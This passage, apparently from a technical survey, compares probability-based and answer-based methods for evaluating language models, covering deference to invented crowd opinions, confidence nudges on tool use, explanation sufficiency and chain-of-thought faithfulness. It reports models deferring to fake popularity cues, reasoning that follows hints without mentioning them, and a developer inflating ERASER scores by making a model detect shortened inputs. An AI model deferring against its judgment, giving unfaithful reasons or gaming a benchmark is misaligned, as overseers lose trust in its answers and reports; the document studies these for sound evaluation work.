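Decision endpoints return both a choice and its probability, which allows a direct comparison of the two on recent models. Agrawal and Mamidi collected 702,000 judgments from Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider. In one test, they asked each service to choose the funnier of two short texts. The request included an invented claim that 80% of previous readers had preferred one text and 20% the other, and told the service to judge only the texts. They then repeated the request with the percentages swapped. This tests deference to other readers, which is closely related to deference to the user.

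| Service | Shift towards the endorsed text | Choices changed after the swap | Choices changed on identical repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 13.5 points | 22.0% | 3.15% |
| Clef Flash | 4.8 points | 10.1% | 3.02% |
| Perplexity Decider | 27.8 points | 40.4% | 0.08% |

Perplexity Decider made almost the same choices every time it received the same request, but its choices changed more easily than those of the other two services when the input changed. An evaluator who took repeatability as a sign of robustness would have ranked the services in the wrong order. An evaluator could have detected an effect this large from the flip rate alone.

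Choices alone were less reliable for measuring small effects. Agrawal and Mamidi also changed which text came first. This moved Jev's average probability by about 2.3 percentage points in favour of the second text on both humour and helpfulness, while the share of choices moved by 0.9 points on humour and 4.8 points on helpfulness. On humour, the confidence interval for the choices ran from 2.6 points in favour of the second text to 0.7 in favour of the first, so the choices alone were not enough to establish an effect. The interval for the probabilities ran from 1.5 to 3.0 points in favour of the second text. An evaluator using choices would need about five times as many pairs of texts to get an interval that narrow.

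Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. When Agrawal and Mamidi swapped the labels 1 and 2 on pairs of responses, Clef Flash changed its choice of the more helpful response in 16.5% of pairs. Only about 3% of choices changed on identical repeats, so most of these changes were not run-to-run variation. But the share of choices going to each label differed by only 4.8 points, so a test of average rates would have missed most of the changes.

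Evaluators can detect some failures from a model's answers alone. When asked separately for the more helpful and the less helpful of two responses, Clef Flash picked the same response both times in 68% of pairs, which is a contradiction whatever the probabilities were.

Adding a cue also changes the prompt's format, which can have its own effect. Adding a heading for each text's author, with the entry "Not provided", moved Jev's average probability for the first summary by 4.7 points. Agrawal and Mamidi therefore compared opposite cues in the same format. An evaluator who compares a prompt containing a user's opinion with one containing no opinion would mix the effect of the opinion with the effect of the extra text.

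### Confidence cues with greedy and sampled answers

The same distinction between rates and flips appears in *Nudgeability* (Saxena and Upadhyay, 2026), a study of nine open-weight reasoning models that could answer questions themselves or call a tool such as a web search. Saxena and Upadhyay stopped each model at the end of its reasoning, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer", and let it continue. They measured sensitivity as the share of questions on which a model called the tool after the sentence of doubt, minus the share after the sentence of confidence.

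With greedy decoding and about 1,000 questions per experiment, the difference was positive in all 18 combinations of model and task, with a median of 20.6 percentage points. Two larger models accessed through hosting companies, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, had differences of 53 to 70 points.

Saxena and Upadhyay then repeated part of the study with random sampling at temperature 1, running three models on two tasks with 100 questions and three random seeds. All 18 differences were again positive, but their sizes changed. For GLM-Z1-9B, the difference rose from 8.1 points with greedy decoding to 13.5 with sampling on one task, and from 3.4 to 4.0 on the other.

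The questions on which the decision flipped were much less stable. Saxena and Upadhyay counted a flip as appropriate if the model began calling the tool on a question it had failed alone, or stopped calling it on one it had answered correctly alone. With greedy decoding, a median of 42% of flips were appropriate, only two points better than flipping questions at random. With sampling, the percentage depended heavily on the seed. For Gemma4-E4B on one task, 36% of flips were appropriate with greedy decoding, compared with 67%, 64% and 41% with the three seeds. Across the six combinations of model and task, the gap between the highest and lowest percentages ranged from 13 to 43 points, while the models' accuracy without the tool varied by at most seven points.

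Saxena and Upadhyay point out that each seed produced few flips, which explains some of the instability. The definition of a flip probably adds to the instability too. Their main measure compares two rates, which single random answers estimate without bias, while a flip compares one random decision made before the sentence with another made after it. Some of those decisions would have differed even without the sentence. This was a minor problem with greedy decoding, where stopping and restarting the model without a sentence changed the rate of tool calls by a median of 0.3 points.

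Even the sentence intended as neutral, "This is the answer I arrived at", lowered Qwen3-32B's rate of tool calls by 31.4 points on one task, more than the confident sentence did. Comparing the doubtful sentence with the confident one avoided relying on a neutral baseline. Evaluators of Fable 5.2 can't run this test because it requires writing text into the model's own turn.

### When a changed decision is the right measure

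If a lender's system always takes the model's most probable answer (greedy decoding), an applicant whose probability of approval falls from 0.92 to 0.55 still gets the loan. The flip rate then measures exactly what happens to applicants, and the fall of 0.37 exaggerates the harm. Flips can also reveal arbitrary treatment that average rates hide, as with Clef Flash, whose changes largely cancelled out.

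But many systems sample their answers, which is a reason to measure probabilities. In the earlier example, the probability of the favourable answer averages 0.90 and a change lowers its log-odds by 0.2 on every question. If the system samples its decisions for a million applicants, the change raises refusals from 10.0% to 11.8%, or about 18,000 more people. A greedy test with 1,000 questions would usually find no flips, so the evaluator would probably report that the change affected no one.

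If the lender's system used greedy decoding too, about 150 of the million applicants would lose their loans. The flip rate would then be the right quantity to measure, but the evaluator would need around 19,500 questions for a 95% chance of seeing one flip. With probabilities, the evaluator could see the shift on every question. To predict how many people the shift would affect, the evaluator would also need to know how many real applicants were close to the threshold.

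The threshold may not be 0.5 either. A lender using a decision endpoint could approve only applicants with a probability of at least 0.9. The fall from 0.92 to 0.55 would then turn an approval into a refusal, even though the most probable answer had not changed. To count flips correctly, an evaluator has to apply the same rule as the deployed system.

Sampled answers support claims about large groups more easily than claims about one person. The corrected distance works because errors average out over many questions. With two answers to each prompt, its score for a single question is mostly noise. To show that a detail raised one applicant's chance of approval from 0.7 to 0.8, an evaluator would need about 290 answers to each version of that applicant's prompt.

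## Testing whether a stated reason is sufficient for the answer

Besides testing sensitivity, overseers often want to know whether a model's stated reason is enough to produce its answer. If a model refuses a loan and cites the applicant's low income, an overseer may assume that low income alone would have led to the refusal. To check, an evaluator gives the model only the stated reason and measures how much support for the answer remains.

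### Support for an answer and matching answers

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations, defined two scores for reasons that consist of words taken from the input. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its original answer when it sees the full input x, and let r be the reason. Then

$$\text{sufficiency}=m(x)-m(r)\qquad\qquad\text{comprehensiveness}=m(x)-m(x\setminus r)$$

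where x∖r is the input without the reason. Both scores are falls in the probability of the original answer, so a good reason has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score.

A stated reason can be sufficient for an answer without being necessary for it. If a review calls a film "gorgeous, witty, seductive", the word "gorgeous" may be enough for a model to classify the review as positive. Removing that word may have little effect on the classification, because "witty" and "seductive" remain.

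An evaluator without probabilities can only check whether the model gives the same answer when it is given only the reason. The table shows two invented cases. In the three-option case, the probabilities of the two options the model didn't choose rise from 0.03 and 0.02 to 0.35 and 0.25.

| Case | Full input | Reason alone | Sufficiency score | Greedy answers | Sampled answers match | Two samples from the full input match |
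|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three options | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 | Match | 40% | 90% |
| Two options | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | Differ | 50% | 50% |

In the three-option case, the greedy answers match even though the reason preserved very little. A model with no information might give each option a probability of 0.33. The full input raised the answer's probability 0.62 above that level, and the reason alone raised it only 0.07. In the two-option case, the greedy answer flips although the probabilities barely changed. With k options, a matching greedy answer shows only that the answer's probability given the reason alone is at least 1/k.

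An evaluator who also measures self-agreement can distinguish the two cases from sampled answers, because the match rate is far below self-agreement in the three-option case and equal to it in the two-option case.

Zahedzadeh and Bahrak (2026) use "sufficiency" differently in *The Sufficiency-Conciseness Trade-off in LLM Self-Explanation from an Information Bottleneck Perspective*, where they test whether an explanation still leads to the correct answer. If a model answers wrongly and its stated reason reproduces that wrong answer, the reason is sufficient by ERASER's definition but not by theirs.

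### Agreement by chance

Two sets of answers can match often just because one answer is common. Suppose a model answers "no" 90% of the time when it sees the full input and 90% of the time when it sees only the stated reason, and the two answers are unrelated. Both will be "no" 81% of the time and both "yes" 1% of the time, so they will match 82% of the time even though the reasons carried no information.

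To correct for this, suppose the reason reproduces the answer on a share s of the questions and produces an unrelated answer on the rest. If unrelated answers match with probability C, the observed agreement is A = s + (1−s)C. Solving for s gives

$$s=\frac{A-C}{1-C}$$

This is Cohen's kappa, which DeYoung and colleagues used to measure how much people agreed on which words supported an answer. If chance agreement C is 0.82, an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of only 0.50.

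To find C, the evaluator multiplies each answer's share among the full-input answers by its share among the reason-only answers, then adds the results. Both sets of shares matter because removing most of the input can push a model towards a default answer. If the model answered "no" every time it saw only the reason, 90% of its answers would match, but C would also be 0.90 and the corrected score would be zero.

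The formula assumes that a sufficient reason would produce a match every time, but sampled answers can vary between runs on the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) criticizes tests of explanations for overlooking this variation. The evaluator can replace the 1 in the denominator with the self-agreement on the full input. If self-agreement is 94%, the corrected score in the example rises from 0.50 to 0.75. The score can exceed 1 if the reason makes the model more certain than the full input does.

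### Comparison with random reasons

Correcting for common answers does not correct for the length of a reason. A reason that repeats the whole input will always be sufficient. A fairer test compares each reason with the same number of random words from the same input.

DeYoung and colleagues compared words chosen for their importance with words chosen at random. They kept between 1% and 50% of the words in each input and averaged the resulting falls in the probability of the model's answer. On film reviews, the average fall was 0.330 with random words and 0.093 with words chosen by LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance by altering the input. On common-sense questions, words chosen from the model's gradients did no better than random ones, with average falls of 0.226 and 0.224 respectively.

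Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, turned the comparison into a statistical test. They first measure how much of the original support a reason retains:

$$\text{retention}=\frac{s(r)-s(\emptyset)}{s(x)-s(\emptyset)}$$

Here, s is the model's score for its original answer, and s(∅) is that score when the input is empty. In their example, a model classifies a film review as positive with a score of 0.78. The words "gorgeous" and "seductive" alone give 0.72, and an empty input gives 0.50, so the two words retain 0.22/0.28, or 79%, of the support.

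The evaluator then repeats the calculation with 50 random sets of two words. If the reason beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%. Basu and Chakraborty describe this as strong evidence for the reason, but their formula gives a p-value of (1+4)/(50+1), or 0.098. To get below 0.05 on a single input, a reason has to beat at least 49 of the 50 random sets. Their main results are more reliable because they average over hundreds of inputs.

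Win rates also avoid a problem with the retention formula, which can make a small change look like a complete reversal when there was little support for the answer to begin with. In the two-option case above, if an empty input gave 0.50, the fall from 0.51 to 0.49 would give a retention of −1.

Comparing only whether answers match gives the test much less statistical power. If the reason reproduces the answer on one question and 41 of the 50 random sets do too, the p-value is 0.82, and no reason could get a lower one on that question. The evaluator therefore has to combine many questions, about 120 for an 80% chance of distinguishing a match rate of 91% from a random rate of 82%.

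The result also depends on how the rest of the input is removed. Basu and Chakraborty either deleted the other words or replaced them with text from other examples. They tested seven open models on four English tasks, using each model's attention weights or gradients to choose the reasons. The table gives some of the win rates for reasons chosen by attention.

| Model and task | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
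|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, whether one sentence follows from another | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, same task | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |

The 44-point gap for Llama 3.2 was extreme, as the median gap across the 21 combinations of model and short-text task was 1.7 points. But an evaluator who used only deletion would have called those Llama explanations reliable, and one who used only replacement would have called them worse than random.

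Hase, Xie and Bansal explained in 2021 that deleting words creates inputs unlike the model's training data, so the probability of the answer may fall because the text is strange rather than because evidence is missing. Replacing words produces more natural text but can add competing evidence. In the film example, the new words include "slow", so the reason has to outweigh them as well as support the answer. Deletion and replacement therefore measure somewhat different quantities, and Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both.

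With deletion, 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and explanation method had win rates below 50%, which Basu and Chakraborty call "anti-faithful". Sixteen of those 18 were between 40% and 50%, so in most of them the reasons did only slightly worse than random words.

The ICE test requires grey-box access because it uses the probability of a fixed answer on every altered input. Choosing reasons by attention or gradients requires white-box access, but an evaluator could instead test words that the model cites. With 50 random sets and two ways of altering the input, the test takes more than 100 calls per question.

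The number of words kept can distort a comparison between explanation methods even when nobody fixes that number in advance. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a measure that keeps each word with a probability equal to its importance score. Suppose one method scores three words 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, while another scores them 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01. Both methods rank the words identically, but the measure keeps an average of 1.5 words for the first and 1.07 for the second.

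Huang and Chan solve this by raising each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. In this example, taking the square root of the lower scores makes them equal to the higher ones, so both methods get the same result. In tests on Llama 3.1 and Mistral models, no explanation method was consistently best at finding sufficient words.

The test requires open weights because the evaluator removes words by setting their internal representations to zero, then compares the full distributions over the next token. An evaluator who sees only text can still apply the same principle by comparing only reasons of equal length.

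### Cutting a written chain of reasoning short

These tests suit reasons made of words from the input. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced tests, still used by researchers, for reasoning that a model writes before it answers. The experiments used a model with 175 billion parameters and collected 100 chains of reasoning for each problem in eight multiple-choice tasks.

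In the early-answering test, they cut each chain of thought short after each sentence in turn. At each cut, they began the model's reply with "The single, most likely answer is" and an opening bracket, then read the probability of each option's letter. They had these probabilities but reported how often the answer matched the one the model gave after the complete chain. In a second test, they inserted a mistake into one sentence, let the model continue reasoning from there, and compared the answers in the same way.

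The table gives their summary scores. Each score is roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over all the places where they cut the chain or inserted a mistake.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Chain cut short | Mistake inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
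| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Cutting a chain of thought short is closer to a test of comprehensiveness than of sufficiency, because the model still sees the question. If the answer stays the same, the missing steps were not needed to reach it. Lanham and colleagues took an unchanged answer as a sign that the model had settled on it before finishing its reasoning, though they noted that such reasoning could still be faithful.

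Accuracy complicates the comparison between tasks. On ARC Easy, the model was right 96% of the time both with and without reasoning, so at least 92% of its answers had to be the same in both conditions, regardless of what the reasoning contributed. The task's low score was partly due to its easy questions.

Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, found a similar problem when they measured how often models from three open families gave the same answer with and without reasoning. Some weak models had high match rates because they favoured one answer letter. To correct for this, Bentham and colleagues divided each model's match rate by how often it chose the same letter after they shuffled the options. The corrected score correlated strongly with accuracy, with an R² of 0.74 compared with 0.025 before the correction.

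The formula explains some of this. With four options, a model that always picks "A" has a match rate of 100% and picks the same letter after every shuffle, so its corrected score is 1. A model that always finds the right option also has a match rate of 100%, but the right option keeps its letter after a random shuffle only 25% of the time, so the model's corrected score is 4. The method counts higher scores as less faithful, so it penalizes accurate models.

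A graded version of early answering exists. *LIFT* (2025) measures the fall in the log-probability of the answer when the evaluator removes a step and everything after it:

$$\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_n)-\log p(a\mid q,r_1,\dots,r_{i-1})$$

where q is the question, a is the answer and r₁ to rₙ are the steps. If the cut lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.40, the score is 0.86, even if the answer stays the same. *CASE* (2026) still counts only whether answers change, both when it cuts a chain short and when it replaces the whole chain with dots.

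Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested whether graded scores are better at identifying faithful explanations. They edited different false information into models so that the models gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, one model might answer that Rihanna is not a singer because it was edited to identify her as a researcher, and another because it was edited to identify her as a lawyer. They then checked how often a metric gave a higher score to the explanation that matched the model's edit.

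Graded metrics did better than yes-or-no ones, but every metric often failed to beat a random baseline. Part of the graded metrics' advantage may arise because the scoring rule counts ties as failures. Random yes-or-no scores would tie half the time and pass only 25% of the time, compared with about 50% for random graded scores.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) also found that when the model's answer was right, metrics of this kind separated faithful reasoning from reasoning written to justify a conclusion with an AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.67. When the answer was wrong, no metric was detectably better than chance, and 69% of the unfaithful reasoning came with wrong answers. A language model asked to judge the reasoning did better in both cases, with an AUROC of 0.83 for right answers and 0.68 for wrong ones.

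### What is left without prefill or editable reasoning

In Lanham and colleagues' tests, an evaluator replaces the model's reasoning with an edited version and then forces an immediate answer. The flagship interfaces no longer allow this. An evaluator could paste a shortened version of the reasoning into the prompt, but the model would treat it as the user's text and could then work out the missing steps in its hidden reasoning. Getting the same answer as before would not show that the missing steps were unnecessary.

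Evaluators can still edit the input. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) does this by replacing the words a model cites with "[REDACTED]". Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, used a similar approach on eight Claude, GPT and Gemini configurations. In one task, a model chose a financial advisor for a client described by 18 facts and named the three facts that had influenced it most. To test whether a fact was sufficient, Pawar and colleagues hid the other 17, called the model three times at temperature zero, and recorded how often it chose the same advisor.

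In 58.1% of these cases, at least one uncited fact scored higher than the weakest cited fact. The figure was 8.9% when the models rated the risk of prompts instead. Pawar and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the number of alternatives, since each client had 15 uncited facts while each prompt contained only three or four risky elements.

Chance can make the results of this kind of comparison look worse than they are. Suppose each cited fact reproduced the recommendation 80% of the time and each uncited fact 20% of the time. With three independent calls per fact, the best of 15 uncited facts would score higher than the worst of three cited facts in about 30% of cases. Calls at temperature zero vary less than independent draws, so chance probably explains less of the 58.1% than this example suggests.

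Pawar and colleagues also tested each fact alone, so three facts that were sufficient only together would each have scored poorly. They acknowledge that their scores show whether an output changed "but not the size" of the change. An evaluator can run the test with only the model's text and control over its temperature setting. Without that control, the evaluator would need more calls to the model and a baseline for how often it gives the same answer to the same prompt.

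Many explanations are not a list of facts or words from the input, so an evaluator cannot test them by deleting everything else in it. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026), in *What LLMs explain is not what they believe*, proposed a test called self-consistent sufficiency (SCSuff). The model answers a question and explains its answer. The evaluator then has the model write other inputs that could have led to the same explanation, and collects its answers to them. If the explanation is sufficient, these answers should have the same distribution as the model's answers to the original input.

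Nguyen and colleagues also proved that sufficiency depends on which alternative inputs the evaluator considers, unless the explanation always leads to the same output. Suppose a model refuses low-income applicants unless they have a guarantor. "Low income" then leads to refusal 99% of the time if 1% of low-income applicants have guarantors, but only 50% of the time if half do. A sufficiency score for a free-text explanation is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator states where the alternative inputs came from.

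SCSuff should favour the model, because the model itself writes the inputs meant to be consistent with its explanation. Even so, explanations were generally insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did little better.

An evaluator can collect the explanations, alternative inputs and new answers with ordinary prompts, so SCSuff doesn't require prefill or editable reasoning. Comparing the answer distributions requires either probabilities or repeated samples. Sampling 20 answers to the original input and 20 to each of ten alternatives would take 220 calls per explanation, plus the calls to write the alternative inputs. Nguyen and colleagues also found that the model's internal states could predict the highest and lowest scores, but that analysis requires white-box access.

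Another test that needs only text checks whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to other inputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used other language models as the predictors. It also replaced each explanation with a different model's explanation for the same answer, to check whether any plausible explanation would help as much. Predictors did better with the model's own explanations in all five model families. This suggests that the explanations contain information about the model that wrote them, but not that any particular explanation was sufficient for its answer.

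### What agreement can refute and what it cannot establish

Comparing answers can refute some claims about a model's reasons. One mismatch refutes the claim that a stated reason always leads to the same greedy answer as the full input. If the answers are sampled, the evaluator has to show that mismatches are more common than they are between two answers to the full input. When the evaluator cuts steps from the model's written reasoning, an unchanged greedy answer refutes the claim that the model needed those steps to reach it, while a changed one refutes the claim that the model ignored its written reasoning.

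The stated reason may have influenced the answer even when the test finds a mismatch. A loan application with every field blank except income is an unusual input, and a model might decline to make a decision. Income could also have been one of several facts that together led the model to reject the original application.

A match cannot show how much support remains, as the fall from 0.95 to 0.40 illustrates. It also cannot show that the explanation is complete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) treats completeness as a separate requirement from whether the answer depends on the stated reasoning. Tests of different requirements can give different results for the same chain of reasoning. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), some chains failed one test because they did not mention a hint that affected the answer. Depending on the model and the hint, up to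 60% of these chains passed the test that replaces reasoning with dots, because removing the reasoning changed the answer.

Exact probabilities measure how much support for the answer remains, but they don't prove that the explanation is good either. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that a developer can raise ERASER scores without improving the model or its explanations, by making the model behave differently when it detects a shortened input. On one reading task, the combined score rose from 0.04 to 0.98 while the model's task performance stayed the same.

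A sufficiency test cannot show that the model used the reason it gave, whether the evaluator reads probabilities or only answers. Suppose a model refuses everyone with a low income and everyone over 60. It refuses a 65-year-old with a low income and cites only the income. Low income alone reproduces the refusal, so the reason passes the test even if the model refused because of age.

An evaluator can uncover the problem by raising the applicant's income and changing nothing else. The model still refuses, so low income was not the only sufficient reason. To learn that age was the other one, the evaluator would have to think of changing the applicant's age as well.

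## When the token probability is itself the wrong measurement

A sufficiency test measures a model's support for an answer. For many current models, the probability of the answer token is the wrong measure of that support, although it is the natural one to use. A model that reasons first can give the same answer a different probability after each chain of reasoning, and a model that answers immediately may use words that the evaluator did not score. In both cases the evaluator would have to sample answers even with the log-probabilities, so losing them matters less than it does for one-token answers.

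### Averaging over reasoning chains

If a model reasons before it answers, the probability that it gives answer a is an average over every chain of reasoning it might write:

$$P(a)=\sum_{\text{chain}}P(\text{chain})\,P(a\mid\text{chain})$$

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses this formula to describe how reasoning helps a model with problems it could not answer directly. A log-probability read at the answer token gives P(a | chain) only for the chain the model sampled, which is one term of the sum.

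*Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) tracks the probabilities of possible answers from p₀, before the reasoning starts, to p_K, after its last token. It estimates the probabilities at each point by restarting the model there many times and counting its answers. An evaluator who wants to know how often a model approves a loan needs p₀, but the log-probability of the final answer belongs to p_K. The most probable answer can differ between the two. In one of the paper's examples, 12 is the most probable answer early in the chain, but 18 is more probable later.

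Suppose 80% of a model's chains lead to "yes" with probability 0.99, and the other 20% lead to "yes" with probability 0.02. Overall, the model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.796. One sampled answer, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", has a variance of 0.796 × 0.204, or 0.1624. That variance has two parts:

$$\text{between chains: } 0.8\times0.2\times(0.99-0.02)^2=0.1505$$

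$$\text{within chains: } 0.8\times0.99\times0.01+0.2\times0.02\times0.98=0.0118$$

About 93% of the variance lies between chains. Reading the log-probability after each chain removes only the other 7%, because it replaces a random "yes" or "no" with the exact probability given that chain. The evaluator still doesn't know what probability a different chain would have produced. An evaluator with log-probabilities would need about 93 runs to match the precision of 100 runs without them.

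Log-probabilities can also mislead an evaluator who has them. Averaging them over many runs and converting the average back to a probability gives 0.45 instead of 0.796, because a few very low probabilities dominate an average of logarithms. The evaluator has to convert each log-probability to a probability before averaging.

Changing a prompt may affect which reasoning chains the model writes without affecting how strongly each chain favours its answer. If changing an applicant's age lowers the share of chains that favour "yes" from 80% to 60%, the probability of "yes" falls from about 0.80 to 0.60. An evaluator who reads the probability of "yes" after only one chain per prompt has a 48% chance of seeing 0.99 both times, and would then conclude that age made no difference.

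In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that a hint can influence a model's answer through its chain of thought even when the chain doesn't mention the hint. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 on which the hint made that answer at least ten percentage points more likely. For each question, they took a chain that followed the hint without mentioning it. They then removed the hint from the question, added longer and longer portions of the chain after it, and drew 100 answers for each portion. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the chain instead of jumping at one sentence. The word "Wait", which often precedes a change of mind, was 30% less common in hinted chains.

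They also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview a candidate for an IT job. On eight prompts, which they chose because the decisions varied, the model answered "yes" in an average of 46% of runs. For prompts like these, the token probability from one run is a poor estimate of an applicant's chances, however close it is to 0 or 1.

### When log-probabilities save more than 7%

The 7% depends on how strongly each chain determines the answer. In every row of the table except the last, 80% of chains give "yes" a higher probability than the rest do. In the last row, every chain gives the same probability.

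| Probability of "yes" after each kind of chain | Overall probability of "yes" | Variance that log-probabilities remove | Runs without log-probabilities worth 100 runs with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 or 0.02 | 0.80 | 7% | 108 |
| 0.90 or 0.30 | 0.78 | 66% | 298 |
| 0.80 always | 0.80 | 100% | No number is enough |

Some evidence suggests that reasoning models belong near the top. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) tested a model that reads images and text on 200 visual mathematics problems. The model answered, reasoned further and answered again, with its earlier answers still in the conversation. After one round, the probability of the answer was close to 1. Keeping the earlier answers in view exaggerates this effect, and the paper expects it to be weaker in ordinary reasoning. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) warns that answer tokens can have high probabilities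 whatever the quality of the reasoning, and recommends leaving them out of confidence scores. Neither paper measured how the variance divides, so the 93% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real model.

Health-record models provide a counterexample. They generate a patient's possible future one token at a time, with tokens for events such as lab results, prescriptions and discharge. The usual way to estimate a risk is to simulate many futures and count how many contain the outcome. Solo, McDermott and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models*, instead block the outcome token during the simulation and record the probability p_t that it would have had at each step. Each simulated future then gives a risk of

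$$1-\prod_t(1-p_t)$$

If the outcome had probabilities of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 at three steps, the method would assign that future a risk of 0.316, whereas counting would assign it zero or one. Solo and colleagues proved that the method never has a higher variance than counting. The reduction equals the average variance within futures, the same kind of term that came to 7% in the reasoning example.

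This method and a simpler one, which adds up the probabilities, both matched the accuracy of 100 counted futures in tests on 11 medical outcomes. Both used fewer tokens, with median reductions between 2.5 and 3.4 times and reductions of more than 80 times for the rarest outcomes.

Much of the difference probably arises because a medical event can happen at any step and often stays uncertain until it does, while a chain of reasoning may determine the answer before the model writes it. To get similar savings on a reasoning model, an evaluator would need probabilities throughout the chain, but OpenAI returns log-probabilities only with reasoning off.

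Some researchers try to get more information from a single chain by scoring all of its tokens. *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) approximates the sum over chains by changing influential tokens one at a time and leaving the rest unchanged. This covers small variations on one argument, but not arguments that would have followed from a different start. According to *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), averaging token confidence along the chain can also mislead, because an effect of the chain's length can look like a signal about whether its answer is correct.

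### When the first token is not the answer

For models that answer immediately, evaluators commonly give lettered options and read the probability of each letter at the first generated token. This works only if the reply starts with the letter. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the most probable letter with the answer six open models wrote out. On survey questions about public issues, the two differed 66.2% of the time for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% of the time for the largest.

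Refusals caused many of the mismatches. The smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in one set of moral scenarios, but its first-token probabilities still favored some answer letters over others. A safety evaluator who read only those probabilities would have reported moral judgments that the model never gives to users.

The prompt's format mattered too. When the prompt included a sample answer of "C", the first-token reading for the largest Llama 2 model gave "C" about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers were more stable than first-token readings when the prompt changed, except in the one model whose first token usually matched its text, where the two were about equally stable.

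These models are old, but a larger, more recent test supports the same conclusion. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) simulated 32 million answers to political surveys with ten open-weight models. It presented the options as words or letters, in the original or reversed order, and measured how often a model's answers agreed across these versions, correcting for chance. For the larger models, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the model had to generate one of the valid options, and 0.76 when it wrote freely and then classified its own text. The methods based on token probabilities also produced more invalid answers, especially for reasoning models.

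Ahnert and colleagues recommend against those methods, partly because the results matched human survey answers less well. That is a good reason not to use them to imitate voters, but a model's probabilities can describe its own behaviour accurately and still match the public's answers poorly. Low agreement doesn't prove that the probabilities are wrong either, because if a model that answers immediately really does favour the first option, its probabilities should change when the order changes.

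The mismatch between first-token probabilities and sampled answers nearly disappears when the format is tightly controlled. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) told four open models to answer with one letter and gave three examples of the format. It compared the first-token probabilities with 100 sampled answers to each prompt and found an average similarity of 0.98, where 1 is identical. Close agreement is expected here, because sampling a one-letter reply at temperature 1 means drawing from those same probabilities. The result confirms that the models kept to the format. The paper says the two methods are not interchangeable for open-ended answers or complex reasoning.

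### One answer in several wordings

A model can also split the probability of one answer across several wordings. In this invented example, rewriting a question more formally changes the words the model uses to agree but not how often it agrees.

| First word of the reply | Original question | Formal question |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| "Sure" | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| "Absolutely" | 0.10 | 0.01 |
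| "No" | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The model agrees 60% of the time in both cases, assuming each reply continues as its first word suggests. An evaluator who reads only the probability of "Yes" would report a rise of 0.20. Dividing by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No" doesn't fix this, because the result still rises from 0.47 to 0.58. Greedy decoding does worse, since the reply flips from "No" to "Yes". Sampling replies and counting them by meaning gives the right result, apart from sampling noise.

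Researchers who use token probabilities usually add up the probabilities of the variants of an answer they can think of. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) combined "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space, but acknowledged that this misses other ways to continue the sentence. Ahnert and colleagues did the same for tokens such as "Don", "donald" and "Tru" for Donald Trump. They point out that many interfaces return only the most probable tokens, so the probabilities of some options may be unavailable.

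The problem is probably worse for refusals, which can start with an apology, an explanation or an offer of other help. The probability of "I can't help with that" could be low in a model that almost always refuses.

### Training and the rest of the product

Training can make a model's probabilities much more extreme without making them more informative. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) made two versions of Gemma4-31B start their answers to school mathematics problems with less probable tokens, then checked whether the finished answers were right. In the base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, accuracy fell from 70% with the most probable first token to 55% with the twentieth most probable. In the instruction-tuned version, the most probable first token had a probability of 0.995 and the twentieth about 0.0000003, but accuracy was nearly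 the same with either.

The 0.995 still correctly measures how often the model starts its answers that way at temperature 1, and is misleading only as a measure of how much better that start is than the alternatives.

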